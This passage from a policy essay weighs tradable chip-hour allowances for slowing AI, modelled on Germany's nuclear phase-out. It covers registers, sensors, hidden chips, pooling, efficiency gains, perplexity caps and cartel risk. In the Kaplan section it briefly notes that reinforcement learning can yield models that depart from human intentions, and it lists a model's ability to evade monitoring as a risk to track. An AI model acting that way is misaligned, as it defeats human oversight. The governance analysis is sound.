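| On-chip counters | Probably years away in a secure form | The seal on the meter |
| Audited logs of computing jobs | Companies keep logs, and outside audits are at the proposal stage | Monthly reports and yearly audits |

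A register is the oldest of these ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed an international register of chips among its policy tools. Under MIRI's draft, each country would list the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors with access to the buildings could begin counting chips immediately, and compares this with having chips transmit their location.

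A register shows the most chip-hours an owner could have used, which for 100,000 chips is 876 million a year. That may be enough, because the regulator could deduct every hour of every chip from the owner's allowance unless an inspector had confirmed that the chip was switched off. If the allowance also assumed constant use, the data centre in the example would receive 2.63 billion chip-hours, which would again last three years. Nobody would then have to measure how busy the chips were before or after the baseline.

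This rule would count idle hours against owners' allowances, giving them a reason to switch off whole racks and have them sealed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses seals and surveillance cameras on a large scale. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

For a finer measurement, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes monitoring chips with external equipment that both sides have vetted. Sensors would record how much power the chips draw, which could show whether they were busy. Network taps would log a random sample of the data passing between chips, which could help show what they were doing, since training with 2025 algorithms needed much faster connections between chips than inference did. A regulator that only wanted to count chip-hours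 could manage without the taps. Power is still a less direct measure than the one Germany had, because the regulator must convert it into chip-hours, and the conversion depends on the type of chip and the job.

A secure counter inside each chip would be the closest match to a reactor's sealed meter. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists hardware changes among the ways to verify how developers use computing. But Scher and colleagues think today's chips have security weaknesses that would let owners get around such controls. Based on a 2024 estimate by other researchers, they expect development to take two to five years, and they had seen no significant progress since that estimate. Fitting the technology to existing chips would take another one or two years. The allowance in the example lasts three years, so it could run out before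 the counters were ready.

In the newest work, Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log every job with its chip-hours and chip type. The companies would convert the total into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publish an externally audited summary, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too easy to cheat to be used for verifying a slowdown. With stronger auditing, they think the error could stay at about 6 per cent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

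If that figure applied to total use, it would come to 32 million chip-hours a year in the example, or 22 days of normal operation. That seems tolerable for phasing down total use, but it would be enough for more than a hundred training runs at the draft's upper limit. The German register was far more exact, with figures to a hundredth of a gigawatt-hour.

At first, it would work best to combine inspectors to count chips, power sensors to detect which ones were running, and audited logs to cover what the counts and sensors miss. This would take many more people than the German system did.

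### Undeclared chips

All these methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by using computing capacity that nobody effectively monitors. Germany's nuclear phase-out did not have this problem, because nobody could have run an undeclared reactor there.

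The more chips a site has, the harder it is to hide. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide because of their size and power use, and think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be very difficult to find. Owners might also split their chips into groups small enough to escape the rules. The draft forbids this, but such groups would be among the hardest to find.

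If an owner hid 1,000 H100s and ran them constantly, the chips would provide 8.8 million chip-hours a year, less than 2 per cent of what the data centre in the example normally uses. A phase-down of total computing could still succeed despite a good deal of cheating on this scale. But the same chips could complete about 31 training runs a year at the draft's upper limit. Scher and colleagues are trying to prevent even one dangerous model, so they argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, however small their share of the total. An allowance is therefore much better suited to reducing total computing than to preventing every dangerous run.

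Granting allowances only for registered chips would at least give owners a reason to register them. Some might even register broken chips, so inspectors would have to test that chips worked before granting chip-hours for them. After that, a chip should count as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, even if it breaks. The draft includes this rule so that nobody can report a chip as broken and use it elsewhere.

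### Newly made chips

Germany banned new reactors, so the list of plants in the Act was complete from the start, whereas a list of AI chips would soon be out of date. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 per cent of it would be in new chips after twelve months, and a limit on the old chips alone would leave most computing uncontrolled. Sales show no sign of levelling off. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

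New chips are easier to count than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still consider monitoring feasible. Under their draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

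Consumer hardware is harder to control. Most home computers have between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, according to MIRI, and nobody would register them all. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post on Plan A, reports that the plan's writers see no need for limits at present. If production were heading for about twice its current level, they would consider tradable permits for consumer chips, a redesign that prevents AI training, or both.

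For data centres, the direct equivalent of the German ban would be to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues mention this option but prefer to let production continue for permitted uses, with yearly limits that allow for replacements and modest growth. Even that growth would undermine a phase-down if every new chip came with its own allowance. Governments could instead give new chips no allowance and let them run only on chip-hours transferred from older ones. Companies could then replace worn-out hardware while the total number of chip-hours stayed fixed.

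## Trading compute allowances: pooling, efficiency gains and delay

If new AI chips can run only on chip-hours transferred from older ones, within a few years most computing will depend on transfers. In Germany, transfers accounted for only about 6 per cent of the total volume. A compute allowance would therefore depend much more on its trading rules than Germany's did, and trading chip-hours is riskier than trading the right to generate electricity.

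### Pooling chip-hours into one model

A reactor that received extra volume could run for longer, but not faster. Isar 2 could generate only about 11 TWh a year, however much volume it took over from Krümmel, and its electricity was the same as any other reactor's. With chip-hours, by contrast, a company could buy many small allowances and use them all to train one model, which might do things that no model trained on just one of those allowances could.

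The data centre in the worked example has 100,000 H100s and an allowance of 1.58 billion chip-hours. If a large training run achieves 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical 989 trillion operations a second, the whole allowance is enough for one very large run:

> 1.58 billion chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 = about 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models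 could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

| Operations in one run | Chip-hours needed | Time on 100,000 H100s | Runs the allowance would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement | 0.7 million | 7 hours | about 2,200 |
| 10²⁵ | 7 million | 3 days | about 220 |
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | 29 days | 22 |
| 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.58 billion | 1.8 years | 1 |

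The figure in the first row would be 5,600 runs if the chips ran at their full theoretical speed. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10²⁵ operations.

Without transfers, the owner would need almost two years to finish the largest run in the table. A company with a million H100s could buy the allowance and finish the same run in 66 days.

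A yearly limit would delay this but not prevent it. If the owner could use only a third of the allowance each year, the first year's hours would allow 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the run could continue the next January. A yearly limit low enough to rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations would leave the data centre with 13 per cent of its normal use.

Governments would therefore also need to cap each training run, regardless of who supplied the hours. The cap would have to cover all the computing that went into a model, including reinforcement learning and the training of any earlier model the company had started from. Otherwise a company could divide one large run into many permitted ones. To check compliance, inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are.

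A ceiling on training would not stop a company from buying hours to run thousands of copies of a finished model as AI researchers. A yearly limit per company is more useful against this, because such research depends on how much computing the company can use at once. With both limits, owners could still sell hours to whoever earned most from running permitted models, which is the usual benefit of trade.

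### Moving hours to monitored sites

German law favoured transfers to newer reactors partly because they were safer, but a newer chip does not make the model running on it safer. Newer chips also usually have more memory and faster connections, which the weighting by speed leaves out, so moving an allowance from an old chip to a new one would make the same allowance slightly more powerful. But banning such transfers would stop owners from replacing worn-out chips. Chip age is therefore a poor basis for transfer rules, at least until new chips have secure counters that older ones lack.

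The rule would make more sense if it depended on whether inspectors can see the chips. An owner who closed an unmonitored site would receive chip-hours, but could use them only in a monitored facility. The regulator would credit the hours only after inspectors had counted and tested the chips, then watched the owner destroy them or move them to such a facility. Otherwise, an owner could collect the hours and keep running the chips in secret.

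Suppose someone has 1,000 H100s at a site that intelligence services might not find, and the chips have three years of their standard life left. Assuming 60 per cent use, the owner would receive an allowance of 15.8 million chip-hours for closing the site. If the owner instead kept it hidden and ran it constantly, the chips could complete about 12 training runs a year at the draft's upper limit for a single run. In a monitored facility, inspectors could enforce that limit and any other restriction on use.

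RWE's credit for Mülheim-Kärlich had a similar restriction, but it increased the total. A hidden site in full use already adds to the world's computing, so crediting it would mostly bring existing computing under supervision. But crediting idle chips would add to that computing, so owners should get fewer hours for chips with no record of recent use. As with registered chips, the credit should cover only chips the owner bought before the announcement.

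### What immediate surrender would cost

Governments could instead take the chips immediately and pay their owners for them. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, based on Scher and colleagues' figures. If a chip loses value evenly over five years, 100,000 H100s with three years left are worth $1.9 billion. The government would pay $1.19 for each of the 1.58 billion chip-hours it prevented, or about $84 million for the chip-hours needed to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

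Owners would probably demand compensation for lost profits too, and buying every large data centre's chips would cost many times more. Still, these sums are modest if the alternative is a serious risk of losing control of AI. Surrendering the chips also removes the capacity immediately, whereas an allowance leaves it in place for years.

That matters more the sooner the danger might come. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. A three-year allowance starting that year would still have most of its hours left. If governments took this prospect seriously, they would do better to pay holders to surrender their allowances, at least at the largest sites.

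The case for an allowance is stronger where governments lack the money or need the owners' cooperation, as Germany did. Governments could also offer cash to owners who surrender their chips in the first few months and an allowance to the rest.

### Getting more out of each chip-hour

A chip-hour achieves more each year, unlike a megawatt-hour. Gains from better hardware are easier to handle than other gains, because the regulator weights chip-hours by speed. Cheaper and faster chips would let an owner use up the allowance sooner, but would not let the owner do more with it unless memory or connections also improved.

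Better algorithms would let companies train more capable models with the same compute allowance. Scher and colleagues estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by two-thirds a year. At that rate, one chip-hour in the third year would achieve as much training as nine in the first. IT之家 reports that McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to algorithms and expects that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs grow little.

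The yearly allowance would have to shrink at the same pace to hold constant what an owner could train with a year's hours. The table shows this for the example data centre, in millions of chip-hours, assuming that the owner starts at its normal use.

| Chip-hours needed for the same result, compared with a year earlier | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total | Share of the original allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
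| Unchanged | 526 | 526 | 526 | 1,577 | 100% |
| One half | 526 | 263 | 131 | 920 | 58% |
| One third | 526 | 175 | 58 | 759 | 48% |
| One fifth | 526 | 105 | 21 | 652 | 41% |

At the estimated rate, the owner would receive less than half the original allowance, and almost 70 per cent of that would come in the first year. The ceiling on each run would also have to drop from 10²⁴ operations to about 10²³ after two years. These cuts would only hold capability constant, so governments would have to cut faster to reduce it.

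Nobody knows how well the past rate of efficiency gains would hold under a limit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Davidson expects this to slow progress at AI companies only slightly, because they probably measure their gains every few months. A limit far below the size of today's runs could slow progress more, so the estimated rate may be too high under such a limit. If AI does the research, though, the estimate could be too low.

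The government would have to publish the schedule with the original grant, because owners who had planned around a fixed number of chip-hours would have a good claim for compensation if the government later took half of them away. But a schedule that nobody could revise might prove far too generous. The government could set a rule at the start for revising it, for example one based on independent testers' annual measurements of how much less computing a standard task requires. Companies would then have a reason to hide their best algorithms from the testers.

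Better algorithms also make hidden chips more dangerous. backslashN points out that the Plan A scenario relied on being able to publish new algorithms safely because every computing cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. At 40 per cent efficiency, 1,000 hidden H100s would take eight years to do 10²⁶ operations. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds a year, a run started two years from now would take less than eleven months. Adjusting registered owners' allowances cannot prevent this, so the monitoring threshold would also have to fall over time.

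### Limiting capability instead of computing

A limit on what models can do would avoid having to guess how fast algorithms improve. Pachocki proposed one on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers usually report its logarithm, called loss:

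> loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next)

OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code, where lower is better, was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5. Its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. That loss means a perplexity of 2.1, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments of code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives 0.68 to 0.70 as the next range to watch.

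OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

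Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes these drawbacks in detail.

Loss doesn't measure the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

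A company could also make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

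Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence of how much progress a limit on loss would miss. It compared 19 publicly downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, their scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The uncertainty is wide, from 35 to 75 per cent of the normal speed. Companies might also put more effort into later training once a cap applied.

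A compute allowance would account for reinforcement learning better than loss does, because reinforcement learning uses chip-hours like any other training. An owner also couldn't reduce the metered chip-hours by making a model predict text badly. But loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a compute allowance doesn't measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the AI evaluator METR who thinks perplexity is better than compute alone for this reason.

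The two measures would work better together. A regulator could limit chip-hours and tighten the limit if loss or overall capability improved faster than expected. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so their present figures can't be compared. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could easily put together a shared test. The test would still need auditors, because a very capable model can score badly. The paper's example is a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity.

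### Saved hours and expiry dates

If chips are worth running for five years and the allowance assumes five years, it may not restrict the owner in the example, who can carry on as before. German reactors, by contrast, could have run well beyond the 32 years their allowances assumed. The restriction on chips would come mainly from giving new ones no allowance of their own. An owner that would otherwise have expanded 3.3-fold in a year, the recent global pace, would have to stay at its current level. A government that wanted cuts in the first years would need a shorter standard life or the shrinking schedule.

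The owner could also save hours and wait for a friendlier government, as EnBW did by running Neckarwestheim 1 at part load. Old chips would lose value in the meantime, but the owner could transfer the saved hours to other chips. Suppose the owner halves its use in the first year and saves 263 million chip-hours. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, two years later those hours will train models as well as 2.4 billion would today, which is more than the whole original allowance. Chip owners would therefore have a reason to save hours even if they expected no change of policy.

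Other ways of slowing AI create a similar reserve. Larsen and colleagues expect that companies under a cap on perplexity would keep finding better algorithms, which they could use all at once if they broke the cap or it was loosened. If companies instead moved computing away from research on more capable models, they could later move it back. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They add that relaxing the limits gradually, or never, would avoid the jump in progress.

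The simplest remedy is for unused hours to expire at the end of each year, but owners would then run anything they could in December to avoid losing them. Shrinking the saved balance by two-thirds each year would work better. The 263 million hours would fall to 29 million after two years, which could then train about as much as 263 million could at the start. If algorithms improved more than threefold a year, owners would still gain by saving hours, so the regulator would need to revise the rate along with the yearly allowance.

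If allowances expired, chip owners would lose hours during a fault or an inspector's shutdown, unlike reactor owners under the 2002 Act, whose allowances did not expire. The regulator could suspend the expiry during shutdowns it had ordered, unless it suspected a violation, but not when the owner chose to wait. These rules should be in the original grant, because adding closing dates later cost Germany about €2.3 billion.

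### A market with few traders

Germany's small market ended up with a single large buyer. Many more companies own AI chips, but few compete to build the most capable models. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, written for OpenAI, describes a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". These laboratories could buy up hours to keep them from rivals, or refuse to sell to rivals at any price.

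A cap on the share of hours that any company could hold would reduce this risk, but it would also limit pooling. Regular auctions with published prices, instead of secret deals like the one for Stade's volume, would help smaller owners find out what their hours were worth. A public register of balances is harder to justify for chips than for reactors. AI companies keep the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons, and rivals could use the register to see how much computing each company had left. The regulator could publish totals and share individual balances only with inspectors.

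Transfers across borders could shift power between countries that do not trust each other, even though the total would not change. Neither the United States nor China would want its companies' hours to help the other build a stronger model. A country with weak inspections could also sell hours and secretly keep using the chips. Governments could begin by allowing trade only within each country. If they later allowed trade between countries, they could require the consent of both governments, so that each could judge the risk to its own security. To prevent fraud, they could also have inspectors seal enough of the seller's chips before the buyer used the hours.

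AI companies would take a legal risk by setting up such a market among themselves. On 9 September 2026, Lehane announced that OpenAI would work with other labs on safety standards, "with or without government support". Nine days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

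A contract that divides up chip-hours is much stronger evidence of a cartel than public statements are. If the companies set their own total and traded shares of it, they would be agreeing to restrict their output, which competition law is meant to prevent. In Germany, parliament wrote the utilities' limits into law. AI companies would likewise face less legal risk if a legislature set their allowances and the trading rules, and expressly exempted the trades it required or permitted from competition law.
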